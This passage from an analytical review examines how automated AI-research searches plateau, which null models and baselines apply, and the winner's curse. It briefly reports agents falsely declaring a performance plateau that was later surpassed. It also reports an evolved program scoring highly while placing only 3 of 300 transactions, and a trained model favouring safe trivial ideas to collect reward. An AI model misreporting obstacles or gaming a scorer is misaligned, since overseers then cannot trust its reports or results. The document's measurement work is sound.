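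Zheng and colleagues link the slowdown to each model's capability, since a model that is good at the task may make most of its gains early and then have little left to find. They propose a rule that uses a run's progress so far to predict the gain from continuing, and ends the run if that gain isn't worth the compute. In a replay of recorded runs, the rule saved roughly a third of the time and lowered the final score by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on ByteDance's tasks. The saved compute can go to other problems, but the rule doesn't raise the level at which any search gets stuck.

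A search can also get stuck because of chance differences in how it began. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on three geometry puzzles, using up to 512 model calls per search and repeating each setting ten times. The average score rose smoothly with compute towards a ceiling, much as in ByteDance's data, but the individual runs looked nothing like that average.

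One puzzle was the same circle-packing problem that *ASI-Evolve* used, and a score of 1 matched a strong published result. Arranging the circles in rows by hand-written rules never got past about 0.89 in any run. One run used this approach for 437 rounds and stalled at 0.82. In round 438 the model tried a standard numerical optimiser for the first time, and the score jumped to 0.98. On another puzzle, which was to space 16 points as evenly as possible, runs could get stuck using numerical optimisers. One run settled on such a program in round 8, with a score of 0.67, and made no further improvement in the remaining 504 rounds, while other runs found a simple construction of two rings that scored 0.96.

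Xing and colleagues conclude that how well a run does depends largely on which family of methods it settles on early. Their method divides the same 512 calls among ten parallel runs and gives more calls to those that look promising. Over eight combinations of model and puzzle, this raised the average score by 12.3% compared with the best of three existing evolutionary search systems. The gain was below half a percent in three of the eight, where existing systems were already close to the best known result. So the method mainly helps searches that would otherwise have started badly. Xing and colleagues say that the model and its instructions limit how high a search can score, and that the allocation of calls determines how efficiently it approaches that limit.

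An agent can also get stuck because of its record of past attempts. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents $20 to $40 of model use on each of four tasks and ran every setup three times. The tasks were two optimisation puzzles, a program for a simulated chip, and a script that trains a small language model in five minutes. As the record grew, the agents made more cautious changes. On one puzzle, a team of four agents went from changing about 150 lines of code per attempt to about 30, and its reasoning shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000.

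Single agents on the chip task often gave up. In 532 of 763 turns they produced no new program, and in nearly all of those turns the agent declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent wrote that 1,710 clock cycles was the practical limit, but it later reached 1,644, and a team using the paper's remedy reached 1,077.

The remedy is to erase the agents' memory at intervals, keeping only the best solution so far. To isolate the effect, Tan and colleagues took a team that had stalled on one of the puzzles and let it make 30 more attempts per agent. The team improved by 9.2% with its memory erased, compared with 1.4% with its memory intact, and spent about $15 instead of $25. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the standard deviation over the three repeats was 6.9 points, but single agents and agents working separately also did better after their memory was erased.

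Forgetting raised the level that the same budget could reach, so the earlier plateau was not the limit of the task. Returns still leveled off, with gains of 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7% over three successive resets on that puzzle. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the search nearing the best possible solution. On the language-model task, the closest of the four to AI research, the second and third resets together improved the result by less than half a percent.

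### Plateaus in AI research itself

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues used models from late 2025 to search for solutions to two research problems. One was to train a small language model faster, and the other was to teach a model mathematics better than GRPO, a reward-based training method, does. In each round, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, the system ran them as experiments, and the results informed the next round. Over ten rounds, Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better results, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. On the mathematics problem, Sonnet reached 69.4% accuracy in round 2, up from a baseline of 48.0%. It had found that a simpler training formula worked better, and it reused that finding in every later round.

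The mathematics result was slightly above the 68.8% that the best student had reached on the same assignment in a Stanford course. On the other problem, the search's best recipe cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record at the time was below 2.1 minutes. That record is a demanding comparison because it came from a public contest in which people had built on each other's work. Still, the gap shows that a search can level off before finding most of the possible improvement.

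Si and colleagues also tried to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas by rewarding it for good experimental results. Its average idea improved, but its best idea in each round did not. Ideas that failed to run received no reward, so the model learned to propose simple changes that were sure to work. On the language-model problem, two such changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The team tried showing the model its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. None of these brought a clear gain in the first rounds, but the team stopped the attempts too early to rule them out.

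### Better models move the curve

The difference between Opus and Sonnet suggests that results also depend on the model running the search, which none of these remedies changes. Xing and colleagues saw a similar gap between two models of about 8 billion parameters. On the hardest of their puzzles, with the same 512 calls and the best allocation method, Qwen3 scored 0.87 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.44.

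A rough comparison using ByteDance's data suggests that switching to a newer model raised scores more than doubling the run time. GPT-5.4 averaged 36.5 points after 6 hours and 39.3 after 12, a gain of 2.8. GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, averaged 48.4 after 12 hours, 9.1 points more than GPT-5.4. Service interruptions affected GPT-5.4 in the second half of its runs, so the true gap may be smaller, but GPT-5.5 was already 7.1 points ahead after 2 hours. *EdgeBench* also reports that, on 18 tasks where models start from similar scores, the gain in the first two hours grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

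A forecaster can therefore use a fitted curve to estimate what a given model would add if it ran for more hours, but not to predict how high the next model's curve will be. Over months, that height may matter more than the current curve leveling off.

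## The case that a straight line of discoveries shows little

Sceptics argue that a running count of successes rises whether or not the system is learning. Both views so far treat the shape of that curve as evidence about how research responds to compute, but sceptics think it means little until someone compares it with what a search without learning would produce. Statisticians call that comparison case a null model.

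### A search that learns nothing

Suppose that every trial beats a fixed baseline with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier trials. After $N$ trials, the number of discoveries $D$ has this mean and standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = pN, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(D) = \sqrt{Np(1-p)}$$

If each trial has about a 6% chance of success, which was ASI-Arch's hit rate, the expected number of discoveries rises in a straight line to 106 after 1,773 trials, give or take 10, even if the system learns nothing.

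Xu and colleagues describe the discoveries in *ASI-Evolve* as designs that surpass DeltaNet, a baseline that stayed the same throughout. If new designs were getting better on average, a growing share of them should have beaten it, and the line should have curved upwards. Defenders can reply that good ideas were getting harder to find and that learning made up the difference. That may be true, but the plot would look the same if neither had happened.

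Some early readers of the July 2025 paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* suspected as much. In a Hacker News thread where Jimmc414 posted the paper, another user described its method as throwing a lot at the wall to see what sticks. A commenter in a LessWrong thread named after the paper thought that the winning designs probably owed their scores to random variation. Both comments are anonymous and neither includes a measurement, so they are weak evidence, but the null model makes the suspicion precise enough to test.

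### How little a close fit rules out

A running total hides changes in the hit rate, because each new point includes all the earlier results. Suppose that the hit rate falls steadily from 7.5% at the start of 1,773 trials to 4.5% at the end. If $u$ is the fraction of the run completed, the expected count is

$$D(u) = 1773\,(0.075u - 0.015u^2)$$

This also ends at 106 discoveries. The best straight line through it has an $R^2$ of about 0.996 and is never off by more than five discoveries. A search with a constant hit rate would typically give a slightly lower $R^2$, about 0.99, because hits cluster by chance. Even a search whose hit rate fell from 12% to zero by the end would give an $R^2$ of 0.94.

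If the line continued, ten times as many trials would give 1,060 discoveries. If the hit rate instead kept falling as fast as in the example, it would reach zero after about 4,400 trials, and the search would never find more than about 166.

A plot of the hit rate in successive windows of trials makes such a fall much easier to see. In the example, the three thirds of the run contain about 41, 35 and 30 discoveries, whereas a constant rate would give about 35 in each. For a search of ASI-Arch's size, even this plot might not show clearly whether the rate fell. The first and last thirds differ by 12 discoveries, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8. With four times as many trials and the same fall in the rate, the gap would be 47, while chance would typically produce a gap of 16. Xu and colleagues track several other statistics in windows of 50 candidates, but they plot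 discoveries as a running total. Windows that small would be too noisy for discoveries, since each would contain three on average.

The team's decisions also affect the line. If the team retrained only about 150 designs at the larger size, as the revised paper reports, the total couldn't have exceeded that number, however good the search was. And if the team took similar numbers of designs from each part of the run and a similar share passed, the count would rise in a straight line even if the supply of good designs was growing or shrinking.

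A forecaster also cannot assume that the same $p$ will apply elsewhere. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, which contrasts its own levelling curve with ASI-Arch's straight line, found that a law fitted in one of its settings failed in another. It recommends reporting the parameters of any scaling law for discovery separately for each setting.

### Records and best scores

Other measures of the same search grow far more slowly. If the scores are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, the $n$-th trial sets a record with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of records is

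$$\mathbb{E}[\text{records}] = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln N + 0.58$$

For 1,773 trials, that is about 8. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best of $N$ scores is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. At 1,773 trials this formula gives 3.9, somewhat above the true value of about 3.4, but it gets the growth about right.

| Expected result with no learning | 1,773 trials | 3,546 trials |
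|---|---|---|
| Discoveries, at a 6% hit rate | 106 | 212 |
| Records | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Doubling the search doubles the discoveries but improves the best score by less than 0.2 standard deviations. A laboratory choosing one design for its next model would care mainly about the best score.

The same formulas can test published results for signs of learning. One of ASI-Arch's 120-result reruns set no new record between its 20th and 100th results. If the results were independent draws, the chance of that would be one in five (20/100). The run with the AI-made knowledge base set at least two records after its 20th result, compared with the formula's average of 1.8. Neither run looks different from a search without learning, although 120 results are too few to rule learning out.

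The timing of the best result is similarly uninformative, because in the null model it is equally likely to come at any point. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, the full team found its best design at iteration 68 of 80, while a version without the agents' assigned scientific backgrounds peaked at iteration 22. The paper presents this as a sign that varied backgrounds help a team escape dead ends, but a search with no learning would peak at iteration 68 or later about 16% of the time, and at 22 or earlier about 28% of the time. The heights of the peaks are better evidence, though they come from only one run of each version. The full team reached 1.04 on the paper's combined score and the other version reached 0.54, even though the full team evaluated slightly fewer designs.

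ASI-Arch's fitness scores raise the same problem. The average fitness of its 50 best designs rose more slowly after about 900 experiments, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their formula rather than a performance ceiling. They may be right, but the null model predicts much the same shape. The average of the best 50 out of $n$ independent normal draws is about 1.6 standard deviations above the overall mean when $n$ is 400, 2.0 when $n$ is 900 and 2.3 when $n$ is 1,773. So a steep rise followed by a slowdown can occur without learning or a formula that compresses large improvements. The continued improvement in loss, benchmark scores and the AI judge's marks isn't decisive either, since a growing search keeps replacing the weakest of its top 50 with something better. The average score of all new designs in each successive window of experiments would be more informative, because it should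 rise with learning and would stay flat without it.

### How many distinct ideas were there?

The count also includes near-duplicates, though the designs that share a name are a minor problem. Xu and colleagues list nine designs under four shared names, and merging these would leave about 100 of the 105.

The resemblance among the rest is more striking, and a sceptic could call them a hundred variations on one good idea. More than 90 of the 105 names contain some form of "gate", "fusion" or "router". Names are a crude guide, but the paper's own analysis also suggests that the designs are similar. The successful designs relied more heavily than the others on a few proven components, mainly gates and convolutions. The five finalists all send information along several parallel paths and use learned gates or routers to combine them.

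ASI-Arch's filter for superficial variants compared the written motivations for designs, so two designs with different rationales could pass even if they computed nearly the same thing. But it would be unfair to expect every design to introduce an entirely new principle. Researchers count the human-designed Gated DeltaNet as a separate contribution, though it combines DeltaNet's update rule with learned gating. Xu and colleagues argue that human researchers also tend to succeed by refining proven techniques.

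The theory in *NOVA* separates all valid results, repeats included, from distinct ones, and explains why the distinction matters for scaling. Suppose some ideas are much easier to reach than others, and the $k$-th easiest turns up with probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. After $R$ hits, the search will probably have found the ideas expected to appear at least about once, which are those with $k$ up to roughly $R^{1/\alpha}$. The number of hits can therefore grow in a straight line while the number of distinct ideas grows more and more slowly. If $\alpha$ were 2, for example, 106 hits would contain about 14 distinct ideas, and 212 hits about 20.

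Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for linear attention, and ASI-Arch's novelty filter should reduce repetition. As a rough check, someone could group the 105 designs by mechanism and count the mechanisms that appear only once. Good–Turing estimation divides that count by 105 to estimate the chance that the next hit will use a new mechanism. If 20 mechanisms appeared once, the chance would be about 19%. *NOVA* warns that this estimate describes the variety in a system's current output, not how much remains to be found, so it would need repeating as the search changed.

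*NOVA* also describes how the count can keep rising after real progress has slowed. As the easy discoveries run out, genuine new ones become rarer, but a test with a fixed error rate keeps passing about as many bad candidates as before. Eventually the bad ones can outnumber the genuine additions. A steady count doesn't show how often noise produces false hits, which has to be measured separately.

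### What a steady hit rate is worth, and what would show learning

A constant hit rate can still be valuable. If the null model is right and nothing else changes, another 1,773 trials should produce about 106 more discoveries, with a typical error of about 14. That forecast is reliable, and if each discovery is worth more than it costs, a buyer doesn't need the system to learn. A constant rate is most valuable when the discoveries can all be used together, such as fixes for separate faults in a program, and less so when they are alternative designs for the same part of a model.

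A collection of competing designs can still be useful for more than its best member. Xu and colleagues had their system summarise patterns in the 105 designs as general rules and apply them to three other model families. At 340 million parameters, the selected variants improved average accuracy by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. But they didn't compare these rules with rules drawn from a smaller set, such as the first ten discoveries, so it is unclear how much the other 95 added.

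If the system is learning, it should beat the null model, and a moving baseline gives a clear test of this. When a candidate must beat the best result so far, every hit is a record, and without learning the hit rate falls as $1/n$. A level rate would therefore be evidence against independent draws, and a rising rate would be stronger evidence. The linear-attention team with sixteen AI researchers uses a moving baseline to reward its agents. A candidate earns a reward only for the amount by which it beats the best design known when its iteration began, so a slightly worse copy of a successful design earns nothing.

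Some loops set records much faster than $\ln N$. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, and the website Garry's List reports 29 in 276 for a run on a larger setup. The null model predicts about 7 and 6 records for runs of these lengths, so both runs beat it if each improvement set a new best. The 900-trial Parameter Golf run set 36 records, compared with an expected 7. Its last 700 trials produced 20 of those records, compared with an expected 1.5.

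These results are hard to explain as independent draws. They show that the loops build on their earlier work, but this is a modest form of learning. Each trial starts from the best version so far, so even random small edits could set many records if some of them helped. A better test would give a second system the same starting points and number of trials but hide all earlier results and analyses from it. If the first system set more records, its proposals would be benefiting from what it had learned.

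The history of a successful design can provide more direct evidence. *Building AI Research Teams* traces its best design through four agents. One added a second kind of memory to the model, and two others refined it. The next revision changed the order in which the two memories updated, which improved language modelling but weakened reasoning and retrieval. A fourth agent used that mixed result to work out which memory should update first, and reversing the order produced the best design of the search. A blind search could also have tried both orders, so this history doesn't prove that the reasoning was necessary. Researchers could test whether it mattered by checking how often agents make the same change when they can't see the earlier result.

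## What a discovery has to beat: the choice of baseline

A hit rate depends on the baseline, because some designs that beat a weak baseline would fail against a stronger one. The search system also needs a baseline. If the same language model can find equally good designs by guessing at random, the loop's memory and analysis add little.

### How far ahead the ASI-Arch designs are

In the final test of the revised ASI-Arch paper, Xu and colleagues compared their five finalists with three human designs: DeltaNet, its successor Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba2, a strong model from a related family. The models had 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows their average accuracy on 14 benchmarks, that average without the BoolQ benchmark, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

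| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Without BoolQ (%) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 50.30 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 50.18 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 50.68 | 16.66 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11 | 50.71 | 16.26 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48 | 50.64 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61 | 50.78 | 16.05 |
| HierGateNet | 51.79 | 50.93 | 16.65 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | 51.24 | 15.77 |

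Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best design gains 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. The best design leads Mamba2 by 0.63 points, and AdaMultiPathGateNet trails Mamba2 by 0.27. On average, the five finalists score 0.56 points more than DeltaNet and 0.22 more than Mamba2. Their average lead over DeltaNet is 0.29 points on the six benchmarks that the search never used and 0.77 on the other eight.

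Gated DeltaNet's results show how easily such small margins can change. Its human designers meant it to improve on DeltaNet, and at 340 million parameters it did, by 0.94 points on a set of seven benchmarks. At 1.3 billion, it scores 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet, a gap as large as the finalists' average gain. Most of the gap comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no question benchmark, where Gated DeltaNet scored 54.0% and DeltaNet 60.6%. Without BoolQ, the gap shrinks to 0.12 points, AdaMultiPathGateNet moves just ahead of Mamba2, and PathGateFusionNet drops just behind it, but the best design still leads DeltaNet by 0.94 points. On perplexity, by contrast, Gated DeltaNet beats DeltaNet, and all five finalists beat all three human designs, though HierGateNet leads Mamba2 by only 0.01.

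The count of 105 discoveries comes from the earlier tests at 340 million parameters. The paper's full results for those tests include two human baselines, DeltaNet at 41.16 and Gated DeltaNet at 42.10, but not Mamba2. All 105 designs beat Gated DeltaNet, the stronger of the two, on both training loss and accuracy. But a baseline one point more accurate than Gated DeltaNet would have left 82 discoveries, at about 240 GPU-hours each instead of 190. A baseline two points more accurate would have left six, at about 3,300 GPU-hours each.

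### What equal training time would change

The finalists also processed training text 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory at their peak. They passed ASI-Arch's monitor because they stayed above half the baseline's speed. The NanoChat search that Ning and colleagues ran used a fixed time budget instead, so slower recipes trained on less text.

A time-matched comparison would give every model the same hours on the same hardware. In the time the slowest finalist takes to process 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could process about 22 billion. The paper's speed measurements list the finalists by number, not by name. If the numbers follow the order of the accuracy results, the slowest is FusionGatedFIRNet, the most accurate of the five.

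FusionGatedFIRNet's loss on Wikipedia text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, is 2.7% lower than DeltaNet's. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, 48% more compute lowers the loss by about 2%, so DeltaNet might recover most of that gap just by training for as long as FusionGatedFIRNet. This estimate is rough, because the law applies when compute is split well between model size and text, and here all the extra compute would go to training on more text. Better software could also make the new designs faster. Xu and colleagues measured speed with a single implementation and list work on efficiency as a next step.

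### A simpler rival: DeltaNet with Canon layers

Another possible baseline is DeltaNet with Canon layers, a small component introduced in Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models*. A Canon layer mixes each token's internal representation with those of its neighbours, usually through a learned weighted sum that spans four tokens. A designer can put Canon layers at four points in each block of a model: before or inside the attention part, and before or inside the feed-forward part that follows it.

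Allen-Zhu tested the layers on artificial tasks that each isolate a single skill. Adding Canon layers to GLA, a weak linear-attention model, let it follow chains of four links instead of one and perform comparably to Mamba2 overall. GLA with Canon layers also matched Mamba2 when both had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Mamba2 already contains a similar component, and removing it lowered Mamba2 to the level of GLA without Canon layers. Much of the difference between the two published designs therefore seems to come from one lightweight component.

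When Xu and colleagues applied ASI-Arch's design rules to GLA, its score rose by about two points to 47.60, which likewise brought it close to the unmodified Mamba2's 47.84. Canon layers alone might have improved GLA as much, but the experiment didn't include them.

The DeltaNet model in ASI-Arch is less bare than GLA because it already has short convolutions that span four tokens, which provide some of what Canon layers do. But Allen-Zhu found that linear-attention models need Canon layers at all four points, with residual links that add each layer's input back to its output, to get the full benefit. DeltaNet with the complete set would therefore be a useful baseline. Several of ASI-Arch's finalists add their own short-range paths, and comparing them with this baseline would show how much their elaborate routing contributes beyond short-range mixing.

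Xu and colleagues have released the code and all 105 designs, so another group could run the test. That group would have to train each model several times. For models of 1.3 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu estimates that random differences between runs can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, while the models themselves differ by only 1 to 2%. An average over 14 benchmarks should vary less than a single score, but Xu and colleagues' table has no error ranges.

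### Random sampling as the rival search

A simpler search might also have found ASI-Arch's designs. ASI-Arch uses code evolution, a family of methods in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and the system keeps the promising ones. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested several such systems against two much simpler methods.

Independent sampling is a random-search baseline that generates many separate programs with the model, runs them all and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors and has it write another batch. Neither method uses scores to decide what to try next.

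Each method had $20 of model use for each of nine mathematics problems. The main comparison was between two sampling methods, sequential and independent, and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system with dozens of adjustable settings. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. On the circle-packing problem that *ASI-Evolve* also used, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, sequential sampling 2.63590 and independent sampling 2.632. The sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. Because of the cost, ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so the ranking on any single problem could easily change with repeated runs. Still, its added complexity brought no clear benefit at this budget.

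A larger budget might change that. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement of 402, and both samplers found 438. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had reached 593 with an unknown but probably much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets. They cite later theorem-proving work in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

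In some cases, the instructions given to the model mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known score, suggests placing larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable numerical optimiser. ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that gave little beyond the problem itself. The same could apply to ASI-Arch, whose knowledge base of human literature is a far more extensive set of hints. Xu and colleagues attribute 51.7% of all its design components to that literature.

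The search space, the set of candidates a search can produce, had an even clearer effect. On a problem about an uncertainty inequality, a previous human result was 0.3523 (lower is better). AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both samplers improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both samplers reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the earlier one. The way people formulated the problem had limited how good the result could be, and all three methods could reach that limit.

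If this carries over to AI research, a steady supply of discoveries may end when a search has used up its current space, and a better search algorithm wouldn't help much. ASI-Arch's search space is much less restricted than one defined by a fixed mathematical formula, because the model can write new code for a whole layer. But under ASI-Arch's rules, the layer must still fit into the existing model and keep the amount of computation low on long texts.

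The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, each with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling beat it in only two. Both samplers beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems, with each method writing 50 programs.

Another test compared agent scaffolds, which are programs that arrange several calls to a language model to answer one question. ShinkaEvolve, a system called ADAS and independent sampling each produced scaffolds for a mathematics competition. The best scaffold from each method was chosen on the 2024 questions and tested on the 2025 questions, where its accuracy was more than 10% lower. When the model was instead asked each question five or ten times and the most common answer was taken, accuracy fell by only about 5%.

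Part of the drop came from choosing winners that had scored well partly by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scores fell even on the 2024 questions, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than the one from independent sampling. Independent sampling found a better scaffold when the researchers retested the most promising candidates before choosing one, but that scaffold only roughly matched a vote among ten answers. A paper that counted every scaffold with a good first score as a discovery would have reported several, although a method with no search did at least as well.

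### Equal attempts and equal compute

The ranking of search systems can also depend on the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five optimisation tasks, giving each system 40 runs of 200 attempts per task. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last when each system had one run and first when each could keep its best result from 40 runs.

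The best way to divide a budget also differed between systems. Given about 800 attempts at a task about scheduling work for language models, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Comparing the systems on one run each can therefore give the wrong winner.

Even an equal number of attempts doesn't guarantee equal compute. An evolutionary system's prompt includes its current program and some earlier ones, whereas a random sampler's prompt only has to describe the task. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same three systems, found that an evolutionary attempt used 5.7 times as many tokens on average as a random-sampling attempt.

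At equal tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and in one of those 12 it was slightly lower. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28% higher. That problem is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues think that repeatedly improving a good solution helps on this problem, while a fresh attempt does almost as well on the other tasks. The long autoresearch and Parameter Golf runs look more like the Heilbronn problem, because they kept setting records by building on earlier versions.

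Oved and colleagues' results suggest that miscounting the budget explains only a modest part of evolution's apparent advantage, although they argue that it explains much of it. Switching from equal attempts to equal tokens reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Checking the programs made a bigger difference in one case. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler had scored five times as high as the best from random sampling, but it placed only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scorer still accepted it. Excluding such programs reduced AdaEvolve's advantage on that task to 2%.

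Some of the small advantages may still matter. On circle packing, evolution led sampling by 1 to 4%, while the best results from AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve differ by less than 0.01%. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, whereas sampling had mostly levelled off, so evolution's lead would probably grow in a longer search. These tests show that the value of learning from earlier results varies a lot between tasks, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

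### ASI-Arch against OpenEvolve

Xu and colleagues did make one such measurement for linear attention. They gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 120 attempts each, and trained the resulting designs at 20 million parameters. ASI-Arch's lowest training loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, while OpenEvolve's was 0.9% below. ASI-Arch's best benchmark average was 9.2% above DeltaNet's, while OpenEvolve's was 6.2% above. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of ASI-Arch that they built specifically for model design.

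Some of that advantage comes from having more designs to choose from. About 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a usable result, compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's, so ASI-Arch picked its best from about 45 designs and OpenEvolve from about ten. Producing working code more often is useful, but it probably comes more from the checks and the debugging agent than from anything the system learned about good designs. Those extra steps also use tokens, and the paper doesn't report how many tokens or GPU-hours each system used.

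The comparison also hints that the choice of language model matters. ASI-Arch's original search used o3 and GPT-4.1, and the lowest loss among its 105 discoveries was 5.9% below DeltaNet's at the same size. With a newer model, the search reached 6.4% below DeltaNet's loss after about 45 usable designs. These figures are only roughly comparable, because DeltaNet's own loss differs between the two tests, so the settings evidently changed. But if a better model can replace hundreds of trials, a forecast based only on the number of trials will leave out an important source of progress.

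OpenEvolve is a strong baseline only if it beats random sampling on this task, and tests by Oved and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. A more informative baseline would be ASI-Arch itself, run with the same total compute but without access to its earlier results.

### Wins over published methods

Some studies count a system's wins over many published methods instead of counting its designs for one problem. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that attempted 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and beat the published method on 86 of them. The average gain was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a minority of very large gains pulled the average up.

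For each problem, an agent first reproduces the published method's results on part of the benchmark. Other agents then implement new ideas and compare them with those results. If an idea looks promising but isn't yet ahead, an engineering agent tunes its settings or changes its code and tests it again. Successful ideas move on to the full benchmark, where they must beat the original paper's result and can get further rounds of engineering. The system picks the best one, removes parts that don't help and may refine it again. Nam and colleagues describe no matching rounds of tuning for the published method. Its human authors presumably tuned it, but the new idea gets extra effort aimed at beating their score.

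Results from a similar system indicate how much extra tuning can improve a method. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOTA*, selected 125 papers with working code that took at most four GPU-hours to reproduce. They reran each method to get a baseline and then had agents look for improvements, which took about five hours per paper. The system improved 105 of the methods. Li and colleagues classify 64 of these improvements as algorithmic changes, with an average gain of 8.82%, and the other 41 as parameter adjustments, with an average gain of 5.67%.

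In those 41 cases, the new state of the art is the human method with better settings. About a third of the published methods could therefore be improved without any new idea. ScientistTwo's median gain of 7.7% isn't much larger than the average gain from tuning, although the two systems mostly worked on different papers.

Nam and colleagues also compare the systems on papers that both improved. On 33 papers from NeurIPS 2025, ScientistTwo's median gain was 7.0% and AutoSOTA's was 3.7%, which suggests that many of ScientistTwo's new methods offer more than tuning would. On four papers from ICLR 2026, ScientistTwo's median gain was 2.2% and AutoSOTA's was 5.0%. Nam and colleagues examined AutoSOTA's changes to ICLR papers and concluded that each was a configuration edit of a few lines at most. On that small set, adjusting the human method typically gained more than inventing a new one. The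 comparison somewhat favours AutoSOTA, because it optimises a single metric per paper, while ScientistTwo tests its ideas on several.

The two teams disagree about what counts as a new method. One of the ICLR papers concerns a model that judges image quality. Li and colleagues call AutoSOTA's change to it an architectural redesign, because the model now combines three summaries of an image instead of using one. Nam and colleagues list the same paper under configuration edits.

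Several of AutoSOTA's larger gains also depend on the choice of baseline. For a system that speeds up text generation, most of the 13.4% gain came from fixing a bug in the released code, so the baseline was a faulty version of the human method. For a model that predicts how mutations affect protein binding, the 15.5% gain came from blending in an older physics program's predictions, which were already in the authors' files.

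AutoSOTA halved a vehicle-routing solver's gap to the best solutions, from 0.914% to 0.444%, but increased the time needed from 3.7 to 103 seconds. A compute-matched comparison would let the original solver use 103 seconds too. All three improvements could be useful to someone who needs the software, but they are weak evidence of how often AI systems find better methods.

A fairer count would credit ScientistTwo only for new methods that beat a tuned version of the published method. AutoSOTA could do this tuning for ScientistTwo's 107 problems, using the same amount of compute on each published method as ScientistTwo spends on the new one.

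## Picking the best of many noisy trials

A candidate that beats a strong, well-tuned baseline may still owe part of its lead to luck. This is likely when the candidate comes from a search, because a search runs many noisy trials and keeps the highest scores, which favors lucky ones. The winners' scores tend to fall when someone measures them again, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. This happened to the agent scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues retested.

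### How much of a measured gain is real

Suppose that candidates' true gains over the baseline average zero and have variance $T$, and that each measurement adds independent noise with variance $V$. If both follow a normal distribution, a candidate with a measured gain of $m$ has an expected true gain of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true gain} \mid m] = \frac{T}{T+V}\, m$$

The fraction $T/(T+V)$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

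For example, suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. Then $T$ is 0.25, $V$ is 1, and on average a fifth of any measured gain is real. The best of 100 candidates would typically measure about 2.8 points above the baseline, with a true gain of about 0.56. The best of 1,000 would measure about 3.6 points above, with a true gain of about 0.72. Testing ten times as many candidates adds about 0.8 points to the best score but about 0.16 points to the true gain.

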